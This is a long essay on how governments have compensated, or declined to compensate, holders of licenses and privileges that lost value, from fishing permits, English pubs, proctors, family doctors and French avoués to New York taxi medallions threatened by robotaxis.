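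Closing the fishery to newcomers limits how many boats can return, provided the government also cancels idle permits and retires the boats. Even then, the remaining owners can fish harder unless something limits their catch. Holland, Steiner and Warlick cite a study that found lasting efficiency gains from the South East Trawl buyback of the late 1990s, where fishers already had individual quotas. The quotas helped, but the government still paid for two more buybacks.

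Regulators must also close a fishery to new entrants early, because if people know for years that the closure is coming, they will rush to get permits while they can, which is the behavior the rule is meant to prevent.

### Buying licenses to let competitors in

Fishing license buybacks pay people to leave a fishery so that fewer remain. A government that buys taxi licenses because of robotaxis would have the opposite aim, which is to let new suppliers in.

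The West Coast trawl fleet could repay a buyback loan because each boat that left meant more fish for the others. Taxi owners who stayed after a buyback would have no such gain to repay a loan from, because they would face more competition than before. The money would have to come from taxpayers or from the passengers or robotaxi companies that benefit, for example through a levy on trips.

The number of licenses the government has to buy also matters. Every trawler that leaves helps a little, so a fishing fund can stop when its money runs out. But if a city has promised not to admit robotaxis until it has bought every taxi license, buying 90% of them achieves very little. The last owners can demand almost any price, and a reverse auction gives them no reason to ask for less. The city could avoid this by making the sale compulsory, as New South Wales did, or by admitting robotaxis whether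 or not everyone sells.

But that second choice would lower the bids, because an owner who expects robotaxis to arrive anyway will accept much less than one who thinks refusing to sell can keep them out.

Some failures of fishing buybacks would be harmless with taxi licenses. If a former owner used the payment to buy a car and went back to driving in an open market, passengers would have one more taxi. Expecting a payment leads fishers to add boats, but it wouldn't add taxis while the city still caps their number.

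## Liquor licenses with and without compensation

From 1905, English pubs paid a yearly charge into a local fund, which magistrates used to compensate the owners of pubs they closed as surplus. American governments that banned alcohol shut down breweries and saloons without compensating the owners.

### The power to refuse a renewal

An English pub license lasted one year, and local magistrates routinely renewed it unless somebody objected. The magistrates refused to renew the license of the Low Bridge Inn in Kentmere, in northwest England, although nobody had complained about how the landlord ran the pub. According to *Magistrates and Licenses*, a newspaper report of the case, the main argument on appeal was that magistrates had no right to ask whether the neighborhood needed a pub that was already open and well run.

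The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument in *Sharp v Wakefield* in March 1891. Magistrates could refuse any renewal if they used their discretion fairly, and they owed the owner no compensation.

People disagreed about what the ruling meant for compensation. A temperance writer quoted in the Wairarapa Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, asked what a publican could say "when he can no longer speak of vested interests". The Spectator's *Temperance Terrorism* answered that the ruling did not really affect the question of compensation. The Spectator's view was reasonable, because buyers had paid for pubs on the assumption that well-run ones would keep their licenses.

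By 1903 some magistrates were refusing renewals to reduce the number of pubs. Lord Burton, a brewer, asked in Parliament whether they could do so to carry out a "prearranged policy", according to Hansard (1903), the record of parliamentary debates. The government had already confirmed that magistrates could refuse a license they thought unnecessary. Every pub in the country now had a higher h in the formula V = R/(r + h).

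### A fund paid for by the pubs

Birmingham's brewers had formed a company to share the losses. It negotiated with magistrates over which licenses to surrender and compensated the brewers who lost them from a fund they had all paid into. The Birmingham area lost over 1,000 licenses between 1904 and 1914, according to the Pub History Society's *The Licensing Acts of 1904 and 1910 and their effects in Salisbury*.

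The Licensing Act 1904 made a similar scheme compulsory across England and Wales. Magistrates could still refuse a renewal without payment if the landlord had run the pub badly, the building was unsuitable, the applicant was unfit or the renewal would be void. For any other reason, such as too many pubs nearby, they had to refer the case to a county committee, which could close the pub only if it paid compensation. Mackenzie's legal guide *The Licensing Act, 1904* (1904) described this as mutual insurance because the money came from the trade and not the state. Shops that sold alcohol to take away paid nothing into the scheme and got no compensation.

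The payment was the value of the premises with a license, minus their value without one, plus any loss in the value of the trade fixtures. For a pub worth £1,500 with a license and £900 without one, the payment would be £600 plus any loss on the fixtures. If the committee and the owners could not agree on a figure, the tax authority set it, and the owners could appeal to the High Court.

Valuers also had to assume that a license was as easy to lose as it had been just before the Act. This kept the promise of compensation from raising the amount paid. In the running example, where a promise of full payment raises the price from $133,333 to $400,000, the English rule would pay the owner $133,333.

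Magistrates could avoid paying compensation by finding fault with the landlord. In *A Practical Guide to the Licensing Act, 1904*, Beal (1906), a magistrates' clerk, expected the grounds of character and fitness to cover most refusals. But he thought that taking a license because of a defective building might seem hard on the owner without compensation, and that magistrates would probably not rely on that reason alone.

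### How brewers and tenants shared the money

Many pubs belonged to brewers, who rented them to tenants or hired managers to run them. The tenant or manager held the license, but the brewer usually had the larger financial interest in the premises and received most of the compensation. The Home Secretary told Parliament that compensation for licenses closed from 1905 to 1907 came to £2,301,583 (Hansard, 1908). Of the money paid out in 1906 and 1907, license holders got £241,004, or 11%, and other people with an interest in the pubs got £1,947,344.

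Some tenants got even less. When the Black Horse in Salisbury closed in the 1920s, the licensee received £28 10s of the £570 compensation, or 5%. The tenant had lost a job and perhaps a home. The brewer had lost the value that the license added to the building, but could hope to keep some of the customers if it had another pub nearby.

Brewers bore some of the cost because tenants could deduct part of the yearly charge from their rent. This rule led to disputes such as *Knight v. City of London Brewery Company* (1911), reported by ICLR.

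### Why temperance campaigners objected

After *Sharp v Wakefield*, magistrates could close every pub they thought unnecessary without paying compensation, but the 1904 Act let them close only as many as the fund could pay for. A speaker in the debate on the bill accepted this, saying that limiting what publicans paid also limited the magistrates' discretion to some extent (Hansard, 1904). Campaigners who wanted fewer pubs had lost a power that the highest court had only recently confirmed, and they also disliked paying brewers for a one-year permission as if it were permanent property.

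On the other hand, magistrates may be more willing to close a pub when the owner won't be ruined. Beal's remark about defective buildings suggests that some did hesitate. Comparing closures before and after 1905 would help settle this, but the totals given to Parliament in 1908 covered money and not the number of licenses.

Between 1913 and 1928, the committee in Salisbury closed eight of the city's pubs and beer houses, about a tenth of the total, for £6,364, or roughly £800 each. At that price, the £2.3 million for 1905–07 would have paid for about 2,900 closures nationally. This estimate is rough because the Salisbury closures came later and payments ranged from £270 to £1,315.

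For four of the Salisbury pubs, the records also show how many customers they had.

| Pub | Customers a day | Compensation | Compensation per daily customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ox | 11 | £270 | £25 |
| Waggon and Horses | 55 | £1,200 | £22 |
| Lamb | 63 | £950 | £15 |
| Goat | 86 | £1,315 | £15 |

The Ox cost the least to close but the most per customer, like the fishing boats that caught very little. Even closing a busy pub may not have reduced drinking much. The Lamb's 63 daily customers, for example, could easily go to one of 18 other licensed premises within a quarter of a mile.

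When a pub closed, the surviving pubs gained customers. This was a problem for the temperance movement, but it made the charge on surviving pubs reasonable, because they got something for their money. If the customers had stopped drinking instead, the survivors would have paid for closures that did nothing for them.

The Salisbury committee also kept collecting the charge after it closed its last pub in 1928. It continued until well after the Second World War, and the local council eventually kept the remaining money. New South Wales kept its taxi levy from running longer than needed by setting an end date in the law.

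### Charging for new licenses

The 1904 Act also required anyone who got a new pub license to pay its monopoly value, the difference between what the premises were worth with and without the license. Magistrates could grant a new license for a fixed term of up to seven years. When the term ended, the holder had to apply again as a new applicant and had no claim to compensation.

Selling licenses for a fixed term is a practical answer to Tullock's transitional gains trap, because the public collects the license rent in advance and the first holder gets no windfall. New York also auctioned its taxi medallions, but with no end date, so buyers paid for rent they expected to last indefinitely. If a license yields $20,000 a year in rent, a seven-year license should sell for about $116,000 at a 5% return, compared with $400,000 for a permanent one. A city that wanted to cap the number of robotaxis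 could sell fixed-term permits and would owe nothing when they expired.

### When every license loses value at once

The English fund resembles the compulsory insurance that Kaplow suggested for people who misjudge the risk of legal change. The fund worked because magistrates closed a few pubs at a time. Suppose a city cancels 10 of its 1,000 taxi licenses each year and pays $133,333 for each. The remaining 990 holders each owe about $1,350 a year, which they can afford from a rent of $20,000.

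Robotaxis could reduce the value of all 1,000 licenses within a few years. The holders who would pay the charge would then need compensation themselves, and they would have gained no customers from the others. An insurance fund could still work if it built up savings beforehand. To save $133,333 for each license over 20 years at a 5% return, every holder would have to pay in about $4,000 a year, a fifth of the rent. It is probably too late for this in cities where robotaxis already operate, so the money there would have to come from passengers, robotaxi companies or taxpayers.

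### Prohibition without payment

Kansas voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol in November 1880, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The law took effect the next May, according to U.S. Reports, the official record of U.S. Supreme Court decisions. Peter Mugler, who owned a brewery in Salina, kept making beer, and a court fined him $100. Large brewing companies funded his appeal to the Supreme Court, where he argued, among other things, that Kansas had taken his property by destroying much of the brewery's value.

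In 1886 a federal judge had accepted another Kansas brewer's argument that a state could not prohibit a lawful business without paying compensation, as Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v Walruff* describes. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Mugler v Kansas* in 1887. Justice John Harlan wrote that prohibition was a legitimate use of a state's power. By his reasoning, a state that stops people from using property in a way it considers harmful has not taken the property, even if the owner loses a great deal.

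National Prohibition followed in January 1920 and lasted until 1933. The constitutional amendment that introduced it gave brewers, distillers and saloon owners no compensation.

The harm argument is hard to apply to most licenses that AI threatens. A city that drops its taxi cap because robotaxis have arrived wants more taxi rides and doesn't consider them harmful. But a state might one day ban human drivers from carrying passengers because robotaxis are safer. Taxi owners might then cite Judge Posner's remark about confiscated medallions, but the state could rely on *Mugler* and refuse to pay.

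Even if a licensed trade does harm, it may still be fair to compensate the license holders. Parliament thought England had too many pubs, but it arranged compensation because the owners had broken no rules and had invested in a lawful trade. A careful taxi driver who was less safe than a computer would also have broken no rules and invested in a lawful trade.

### New Mexico's cheaper licenses

New Mexico has limited its liquor licenses since the early 20th century, and by 2021 they were worth roughly half a million dollars each, according to New Mexico Political Report's *decades of limited liquor licenses makes them high commodities* (2021). Some had sold for more than $1 million. Under state law, a license belongs to the state and gives its holder no vested property right, but holders of the older licenses can sell them, lease them and use them as security for loans (Justia, *2021 New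 Mexico Statutes*, 2021). As with Quebec's taxi permits, a bank could treat a license as property even though the state did not have to pay the holder for it.

In early 2021 legislators proposed new licenses for restaurants that serve spirits with meals. The February version of the bill set the fee at $3,000. Mike Cheney, who owned a bar and liquor store, said he might default on his loan if his license lost half its value. The state bankers' association confirmed that many owners had pledged their licenses as collateral and said banks might have to foreclose.

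In KRWG's *New Mexico bar owners say liquor license bill would bankrupt them* (2021), the bill's sponsor, Antonio "Moe" Maestas, said legislators wanted to buy back the old licenses but could not because a buyback would be unconstitutional. The state supreme court had ruled in the 1980s that licenses were not property. New Mexico's constitution restricts gifts of public money to private businesses, and a buyback was probably ruled out because paying for something the state already owns looks like a gift. So the ruling that spared the state from having to compensate holders also made it harder to compensate them voluntarily.

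Holders suggested other ways to protect their investment. Marci Dickerson, who had three licenses, wanted the state to split each license into three so that holders could sell two. That would have increased the supply of licenses and given the proceeds to the people who stood to lose, but restaurants would still have had to buy from them.

Legislators turned to tax relief instead. They first considered helping to pay for it with a 2% tax on alcohol sales, which would have added 12 cents to a $6 beer. J.R. Palermo, whose family restaurant in Santa Fe dated from 1950, objected to the tax too, according to New Mexico Political Report (2021). It would have fallen partly on the businesses it was meant to help, because they sold the drinks. The title of the final act, the New Mexico Legislature's *HB 255*, lists tax deductions for license holders but no new alcohol tax.

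From 2022 to 2025, holders could deduct up to $50,000 a year of alcohol sales from their taxable receipts. At a tax rate of 7%, this saved them up to $3,500 a year, or $14,000 over four years, which is less than 3% of the price of a $500,000 license. Dispenser's licenses, which cover both bars and liquor stores, qualified only if takeout made up less than half of their alcohol sales. Maestas had insisted that package licenses, which liquor stores use, would not lose "a dime", but the stores' association said the new home delivery rules would hurt its members.

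The loss was smaller than many holders had feared. Carol Wight, head of the New Mexico Restaurant Association, estimated that licenses bought for $300,000 to $350,000 lost about $50,000 on average, and said some still sold at full value (Edible New Mexico's *New Liquor Laws Provide Opportunity*). By her figures, the tax relief covered at most about 28% of the average loss. Her estimate is not an independent study, but a modest fall is plausible because the new licenses were only for restaurants, so anyone who wanted to open a bar still needed an old one.

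The deduction cost the state and local governments about $6.9 million in the three fiscal years to 2025, according to the Tax Analysis, Research and Statistics Office's *2025 New Mexico Tax Expenditure Report* (2025). Some of that probably went to businesses that did not qualify. Claims fell from 1,340 in 2024 to 389 in 2025, which the office attributed to compliance efforts. It listed no evaluation of whether the relief worked. The law did lead to a lawsuit, but the plaintiff was a gas station company objecting to a ban on most alcohol sales at gas stations in one county, according to the Associated Press's *Gas station operator sues New Mexico over new liquor law*.

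Tax relief would be a poor way to compensate people whose customers switch to AI. In New Mexico, a busy restaurant could use the whole deduction even if its license had lost little value, while a bar that closed had no sales to deduct. A taxi owner who lost every passenger to robotaxis would likewise have no fares to deduct.

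## Lawyers and doctors who were paid for lost privileges

Governments have sometimes paid professionals for lost privileges, even though these often have no price that a government can find out, as taxi plates, fishing permits and pubs did. England gave its probate lawyers a pension in 1857, Britain paid family doctors from 1948 for losing the right to sell their practices, and France bought out its appeal-court lawyers in 2012. These lawyers and doctors could all keep working in their fields, which made it hard to say what they had lost.

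### Half a proctor's income for life

Until 1858, church courts in England dealt with wills. Proctors, the lawyers who practiced there, had the exclusive right to prove a will, which means getting a court to accept it as valid. The UK Parliament's *Court of Probate Act 1857* moved this work to a new state court and let about 10,000 solicitors compete for it.

London had at most 120 proctors. Richard Malins, the member of Parliament who argued their case, said that trainees often paid a premium of 800 or 1,000 guineas and that admission cost at least £1,200, according to Hansard. The government had first offered no compensation because its bill left the London proctors most of their exclusive work. When the House of Commons voted to let district offices handle wills of any value, Malins offered a bargain in which the proctors would give up their monopoly in return for an annuity:

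yearly payment for life = ½ × average yearly profit from the lost business

Malins wanted to average the proctors' profits over five years. The government promised instead to use its own clauses from 1856, which, according to the Attorney General, Richard Bethell, used a three-year average. A proctor who had made a profit of £700 a year from wills would get £350 a year for life, however much he earned afterwards.

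Bethell had also suggested waiting three years, comparing each proctor's earnings with what he had made before the reform, and compensating him for any fall. That would have measured the actual loss, while the annuity was only a guess at it. But it would have rewarded proctors for working less during those three years, and another member pointed out that an old proctor might die before they ended. Malins chose the annuity because it was certain.

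The annuity was worth more to young proctors, who needed it less because they had more time to build up a new practice. At a 5% rate of return, £350 a year is worth about £4,900 to a proctor who lives another 25 years and about £2,700 to one who lives another ten.

The Treasury's first estimate of the claims was £250,000 a year. By March 1859 a commission had reduced the expected cost to no more than £130,000, according to Hansard. It had checked the claims against income tax records and found that some men who claimed to have earned many thousands a year had reported very different incomes to the tax authorities. It had so far awarded £123,260 a year, of which London proctors got £52,000, English country proctors £12,500, Irish proctors £8,900, and judges and officials of the old courts the rest.

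These awards still look generous. If London had 120 proctors, they received an average of £433 a year each. In 1855 the proctors' own estimate of their income from all work had averaged no more than £700, and half of that is £350. Either their incomes had risen or the commission had missed some exaggerations.

Malins had promised that existing fees on wills would cover the annuities, at no new cost to the public. The government kept part of the old proctor's fee for this purpose. But by 1859 the fees brought in only about enough to run the new court, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer said the compensation would cost the country £130,000 a year.

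### How members of Parliament argued about it

John Roebuck, who opposed the payment, said that hand-loom weavers had repeatedly asked Parliament for compensation when machines took their work, and got nothing. Railways had hurt the turnpike trusts, which charged tolls on roads, and nobody had compensated them either. If everyone harmed by a public benefit had a right to payment, he said, "there would be an end to all improvement."

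Roebuck's better example was the new county courts, because machines rather than a law had put the weavers out of work. Parliament had created the courts, which had taken much of the barristers' business, and nobody had proposed to compensate the barristers. Lord John Russell, a former prime minister, answered that law reforms usually created new legal work to replace the old, but the reform at issue destroyed the proctors' whole occupation. He added that the law limited the number of proctors, that they had paid heavily to enter the profession, and that they were something like public officers because they checked wills for errors on the public's behalf.

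Russell's point about entry costs is a good reliance argument. His claim that the reform destroyed the proctors' occupation is weaker, because they could still handle wills. Bethell had predicted in 1855 that their experience would let them compete successfully with solicitors.

The Lord Chancellor, who had introduced the bill in the House of Lords, said that losing some of one's practice was not a legitimate ground for compensation, according to Hansard, but he accepted the Commons' changes to get the bill passed. Lord St Leonards called the cost alarming and feared an inconvenient precedent. Bethell later said that the proctors' influential friends had made compensation a condition of passing the bill.

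Court officials received even better compensation than proctors, some despite a clear warning. Under an 1836 law, people appointed to certain church court posts from then on would have no claim if Parliament abolished the post. Henry Raikes became registrar at Chester in 1837 and was earning more than £5,000 a year by 1857. Roebuck wanted to hold him to the law. Bethell replied that Parliament had left it unused for so long that it had "grown rusty", and members voted 149 to 81 to keep compensation, on a lower scale, for officials in Raikes's position. Raikes received £3,300 a year and promised a third of it to charitable and church purposes.

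After the vote on Raikes, an official had good reason to disregard the next such warning, so it would not have met Michelman's standard.

### The right to sell a medical practice

Before 1948, a British family doctor could sell his practice when he retired. The buyer paid for goodwill, expecting the existing patients to stay. The *National Health Service Act 1946* banned these sales for doctors who joined the new public service and compensated them for the lost right to sell.

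The government fixed the total at £66 million and divided it according to the goodwill each doctor had lost. In a partnership, each doctor could claim for his own share. If a practice accounted for one ten-thousandth of all the goodwill, its owner was due £6,600, whatever a buyer would have paid. The fixed total, which the proctors' annuities lacked, protected taxpayers from exaggerated claims, because a doctor who overstated the value of his practice would take money from other doctors and not from the Treasury.

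A doctor normally received the money when he retired, although the government could pay earlier in cases of hardship and paid out if he died. He would not have sold his practice before retiring either, but a practice sold in 1965 would have fetched a 1965 price, while the compensation stayed at the amount set when the service began.

By March 1964, £27.3 million was still unpaid, about 41% of the original fund. Adjusted for the rise in consumer prices since 1946, that was equivalent to about £50 million (Hansard, 1964). Of the doctors still waiting for payment, 448 would be 70 or older at the end of 1965, and another 931 would be between 65 and 69 (Hansard, 1965).

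The Ministry of Health (1966) then let doctors collect the money at a certain age even if they were still working. The age was 70 in July 1966 and fell in yearly steps to 65 in April 1971. According to Hansard (1971), the government still owed £7.9 million that November, worth only £3.3 million in 1948 money, a loss of 58%. A doctor who had been due £4,000 and was paid in 1971 received the equivalent of about £1,670 in 1948 money.

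The government owed interest on the unpaid sums. But prices had risen by almost 4% a year on average, so if a doctor spent the interest as it came in, the capital would have lost real value. The youngest doctors waited longest and lost the most to inflation, whereas the proctors' scheme had favored the young. Linking the doctors' payments to prices would have solved most of the problem, but it would also have removed the limit on what the government had to spend.

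*Deacon v Yaseen*, an English court judgment published by the National Archives, cites a 2006 law that keeps the ban on selling the goodwill of a public practice, with some exceptions. Doctors who joined later therefore had nothing to sell when they retired, but they had not had to borrow to buy a practice either. By paying one generation of doctors, the government avoided the transitional gains trap for those who followed.

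This payment was separate from the other concessions doctors won in 1948. Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, is often quoted as saying that he stuffed doctors' mouths with gold, but the remark is usually taken to refer to hospital consultants, who could keep private patients and treat them in public hospitals, and who had no family practices to sell. Family doctors worried that the government would turn them into salaried employees. In early 1948, when the compensation was already law, they voted heavily against joining the National Health Service. They joined after Bevan promised to rule out a full-time salaried service. Parliament then banned such a service, and did not relax the ban until the *National Health Service Act 1966* (1966).

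The compensation was for the value of an established business, not for the medical license, which doctors kept along with its protection from unqualified competitors. The fish exporter in *Manitoba Fisheries* was similarly compensated for its lost trade.

### Valuing a French legal office

In France, most civil appeals used to require two lawyers. An avocat argued the case, but only an avoué could file the documents. A law of January 25, 2011 ended this monopoly and merged the avoués into the avocats' profession from the start of 2012. Gélard (2014), in *La mise en œuvre de la loi réformant la procédure d'appel*, counted 430 avoués in 235 offices, with 1,800 employees.

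An avoué had to pass a professional examination and also obtain an office. Under a law of 1816, the holder of an office could propose to the justice minister a successor, who paid the holder for the nomination. The avoués therefore held both a qualification license and something close to a quota license, and France compensated them for the second, which had a price.

France had already bought out one such group in 2001. These were ship brokers, who had the exclusive right to handle certain paperwork for foreign ships and who could also sell their offices. Conseil constitutionnel's *Monopole des courtiers interprètes et conducteurs de navires* (2011) reproduces the formula:

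value = 0.5 × (average yearly revenue + 3 × average yearly operating surplus) × share of revenue from the monopoly

The averages covered five years. An office with €600,000 in revenue and a surplus of €200,000, all from the monopoly, would be worth €600,000. The brokers received 65% of the value, or €390,000 in this example.

A formula like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute because the figures come from tax returns. But it gives the same result for an office in a growing port as for one in a declining port with the same past accounts, even though buyers would pay more for the office in the growing port.

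Parliament raised the avoués' compensation to 100% of the value of their offices and left the amount to the judges who value expropriated property. A commission first made each office an offer, which the avoué could accept or challenge in court. Of the 235 offices, 220 accepted, 13 went to court and two did not reply.

The avoués received €292 million on this basis, or about €1.2 million per office. Nearly all of them took an advance, so they waited months for part of their money, not decades like the British doctors. Another €12.2 million went to avoués who shared in a firm's profits through their work but owned none of its capital.

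### What the Constitutional Council allowed

The Senate added compensation beyond payment for the office, covering damage to the avoués' careers, economic loss and various related losses. On January 20, 2011, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out these additions.

The Cour de cassation (2016), France's highest civil court, later restated its reasons for not compensating avoués for future losses or damage to their careers. The law had abolished their public office but not their work, and they could now do everything other lawyers did. Their future losses were therefore uncertain, and damage to their careers had no direct link to the abolished office. In the court's view, paying for such losses would waste public money and breach the principle that citizens should share public burdens equally.

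The Council had used that principle differently in the ship brokers' case. In 2001 it held that losing a professional monopoly is not a loss of property, much as the Quebec Court of Appeal did for taxi permits. But it still asked whether the brokers were bearing an unfair share of the cost of a public reform, and found that compensation of 65% was enough to prevent that. French law therefore gives some protection to people who lose a privilege, without treating the privilege as property. The same principle can also make compensation unconstitutional when it is too generous.

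Gélard reported that avoués who became avocats had lost nearly half their former income, because the law no longer provided them with clients and they had to find their own. Two from Caen claimed income losses of €2.4 million and €1.6 million, as well as lost pension rights. They also still owed €131,495 and €145,597 on the loans used to buy their office. Some lower-court judges had awarded a flat €150,000 per office for economic loss, but the Cour de cassation held that the Council's decision ruled out any claim for career or economic loss caused by the law.

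The Council's result is easier to defend than its claim that the losses were uncertain. Paying avoués both the full price of the office and their lost income would partly count the same money twice, as with Queensland's payments to fishers. The rest of that income was pay for work, which avoués could still earn elsewhere after the reform.

The ruling also kept the cost down. According to the Assemblée nationale, the profession had told the justice ministry that compensating every kind of loss would cost €906 million. By 2014 the fund had paid avoués and their employees about €379 million, or 42% of that estimate.

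### A fee on appeals

The state funded the reform by charging each party €150 in appeals where a lawyer was compulsory, and it planned to keep the fee until the end of 2018. A state bank, the Caisse des dépôts, advanced the money so that the avoués did not have to wait for the fees.

The justice ministry expected the fee to raise €41 million a year, but in 2013 it raised €23 million. Officials told Gélard that several large groups of cases, such as disputes over parental authority, did not require a lawyer and so were exempt. Parties who shared a lawyer paid only once between them, and fewer people were appealing. The fund had already paid out about €397 million, which would take more than 17 years to recover at €23 million a year, even without interest.

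The 2015 budget law raised the fee to €225 and extended it to 2026, according to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale. In L'Echo du Mardi's *Les avocats vauclusiens se mobilisent pour préserver le droit d'appel*, lawyers complained that this "provisional" charge had lasted so long that everyone now thought it was permanent. France raised and extended the fee after its revenue forecast proved wrong, whereas New South Wales raised and extended its taxi levy after increasing the compensation.

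The reform was supposed to make appeals cheaper by ending the fixed tariff that avoués charged. Gélard found no sign of this by 2014, since people who appealed now paid the flat fee plus whatever their avocat charged for filing the documents. Two other changes to appeals took effect at about the same time, so the effect of abolishing the avoués was hard to isolate. But a flat fee is a poor way to pass on a reform's gains to the people it is meant to help, and it is hardest on those with small claims.

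### Staying in the profession

The three governments measured different things, and left the professionals with different prospects.

| | Proctors | Family doctors | Avoués |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for | Expected income | Goodwill of a practice | A saleable office |
| Form | Annuity for life | Lump sum, usually at retirement | Lump sum within about a year |
| Work afterwards | Wills, in competition with solicitors | The same patients | Any work open to an avocat |
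| Main source of money | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | People who appealed |

The family doctors gave up the least, because they kept their patients and lost only the money from selling their practices. The avoués could still do their old work but lost their monopoly on it. The proctors were in much the same position, except that they kept their monopoly in the Admiralty court, which heard shipping cases, a little longer. The House of Lords had removed a clause that would have opened that court to other lawyers. The proctors still had this monopoly in March 1859, while drawing annuities for what they had lost elsewhere.

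Only the proctors' method could work for a license with no sale price, such as a lawyer's today, but it is also the least precise. A payment for an office or a practice can start from what buyers have paid. Paying proctors half their profit was a rough compromise, and nobody tried to find out how much of the profit was license rent and how much was pay for their work.

People who worked for the proctors got very little. Twelve or thirteen trainees had paid an average of 1,000 guineas each to enter a profession that was about to lose its privileges. Malins asked the Commons to compensate them too, but it refused by 113 votes to 57. Bethell said their cases did not fit any definite principle, although the trainees had relied on the old rules just as their employers had. Members also rejected a proposal to let experienced managing clerks qualify as proctors, which would have cost taxpayers nothing.

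In France, anyone who lost a job because of the reform received a month's pay for each year of service, up to 30 months. By 2014, 1,530 people had received €74.8 million, an average of about €49,000. Employees got about a fifth of all the compensation, a far larger share than crews got in Australia's fishing buyback.

Finding them new work was harder. Most were women who had started young, had few formal qualifications and were older than the average worker. The government had promised them jobs in the courts, but it could not reserve places for them in the competitive examinations. Only one became a court clerk through the examinations. The government recruited another 58 directly, mostly as administrative assistants.

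A special agency helped employees look for work, but only 525 of the 1,530 signed up. By the end of 2013, 241 of them had found a job or started a business, and 158 were in training. Some of the others may have lost their right to the agency's help because their old employer rehired them on a short contract. About a hundred had retired, according to the avoués' professional body. The ministries told Gélard that they did not know what had happened to the roughly 1,000 people who never signed up.

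## New York taxi medallions and the robotaxi dispute

New York City bailed out indebted taxi owners in 2021, but they kept their medallions, so robotaxis may now hurt the same people who lost most to Uber. Unlike a proctor's monopoly on wills, a medallion has a market price, which was about $100,000 in October 2026. The city hasn't offered to buy medallions. The dispute is about whether robotaxi companies should have to use existing medallions, pay into a fund for drivers, or stay out of the city.

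### How the city profited from rising prices

Medallion prices grew by about 10% a year for 66 years, according to a presentation by Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, described in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025). At that rate, a price rises more than 500-fold over the period. A buyer who saw this record could easily conclude that medallions were safe.

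The city encouraged that belief. In April 2013, the New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission's *Fare and Lease Cap Report* described rising prices and high returns as "signaling a healthy and robust taxicab industry". But a high medallion price mainly shows that licenses are scarce. Ten months after the report, the city held the auction where winning bids reached $965,000. A New York Times investigation in 2019 put the city's income from selling medallions and taxing private sales at more than $855 million.

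The same investigation found that lenders had let drivers buy medallions with little or no money down. Many loans required only interest payments and came due within a few years, so borrowers had to refinance, which worked only while prices kept rising. Suppose a driver borrowed $700,000 at 5% to buy a $1 million medallion that yielded a rent of $50,000 a year, a 5% return. Her interest would be $35,000 a year. If ride-hailing then cut the rent to $10,000, she would be $25,000 a year short before repaying any of the principal.

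App rides outnumbered yellow cab rides within about five years of Uber's arrival, while the city did not cap the number of app cars, according to Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026). The table shows medallion prices through the collapse, using figures from Taxi Times, AutoMarketplace, Daus's *In Depth with Daus*, and Nessen and Khalifeh's *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026).

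| Date | Price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Up to $1.3 million |
| About 2017 | $241,000 (one sale) |
| May 2021 | $79,106 (average) |
| May 2022 | $137,330 (average) |
| October 2025 | $115,000 |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 |

Many owners never got to sell at these prices. Shenwick (2018) reports that 99 of the 106 medallion sales in October 2018 were foreclosures. He left them out of his price analysis because the sellers had no choice. Several drivers died by suicide in those years.

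### The debt relief of 2021

In March 2021 the city offered a $65 million relief fund, mostly as $20,000 grants to help each owner renegotiate a loan. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, thought this was far too little for people who owed hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its members went on a hunger strike that autumn, and Zohran Mamdani, then a state legislator and now the mayor, joined them.

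In November the city agreed to better terms with the union and Marblegate, an investment fund that had bought many of the loans. The lender would cut each loan to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the $170,000 the driver still owed. The agreed terms were 5% interest over 20 years, or $1,122 a month. Interest rates rose before the program started in 2022, and the final terms were 7.3% over 25 years, or $1,234 a month. That raised the driver's total repayment from about $269,000 to about $370,000.

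The grants cost the city $60 million for every 2,000 loans, plus whatever it might have to pay on the guarantee.

A buyback would have done much less for the drivers. Under the agreement, the lender of a driver who owed $500,000 wrote off $300,000, the city paid $30,000, and the driver kept her medallion and her work. If the city had instead bought her medallion at the May 2021 average price of $79,106, it would have spent more than twice as much up front, and she would still have owed over $420,000 without a cab to earn the money.

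The lender, Marblegate, also had good reason to accept. Foreclosure would have brought it a medallion worth $79,106, while the agreement brought it $30,000 in cash and a $170,000 loan that the guarantee made safe. The guarantee was therefore worth a lot to Marblegate, though the city paid nothing for it at the time.

The relief depended on people's debts. Owners got nothing if they had already paid off their loans or if their lenders had foreclosed in 2018.

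The guarantee also gave the city a financial interest in how robotaxis affect taxi incomes. After four years of payments on the final terms, a driver still owes about $159,000 on a medallion worth $100,000. If robotaxis take her passengers and she stops paying, the city has to cover the lender's loss. Every 1,000 such defaults could cost the city up to $159 million, minus the medallions' remaining value.

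### Eight cars and two expired permits

In August 2025, Waymo got a city permit to test eight cars in part of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a person behind the wheel of each. The city later extended the permit to March 31, 2026 (City & State, *Could self-driving cars be on a collision course with Zohran Mamdani?*, 2025). The city's transportation department reported no collisions, according to Vital City. The city and state permits then expired (Gizmodo, *Waymo Has Stopped Testing Its Robotaxis in New York City*), and Mamdani's administration has not renewed the city permit.

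Governor Kathy Hochul had meanwhile proposed allowing driverless services elsewhere in the state. Cities such as Buffalo could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part. She withdrew the plan on February 19, 2026, before legislators had formally considered it, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Her spokesman said the plan did not have enough support. Route Fifty cites a New York Times report that she wanted labor unions to help with car insurance reform, which mattered more to her.

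Waymo's opponents include groups that usually disagree with each other. The Taxi Workers Alliance wants a moratorium on robotaxis, and so, at least in effect, does the Transport Workers Union, which represents subway and bus workers. Streetsblog Empire State reports that the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, backs a bill to ban robotaxis statewide. Uber has also said New York should slow down, though it denies that this has anything to do with competition from Waymo. A fund for drivers wouldn't satisfy all of these opponents, because Uber would still face a new competitor.

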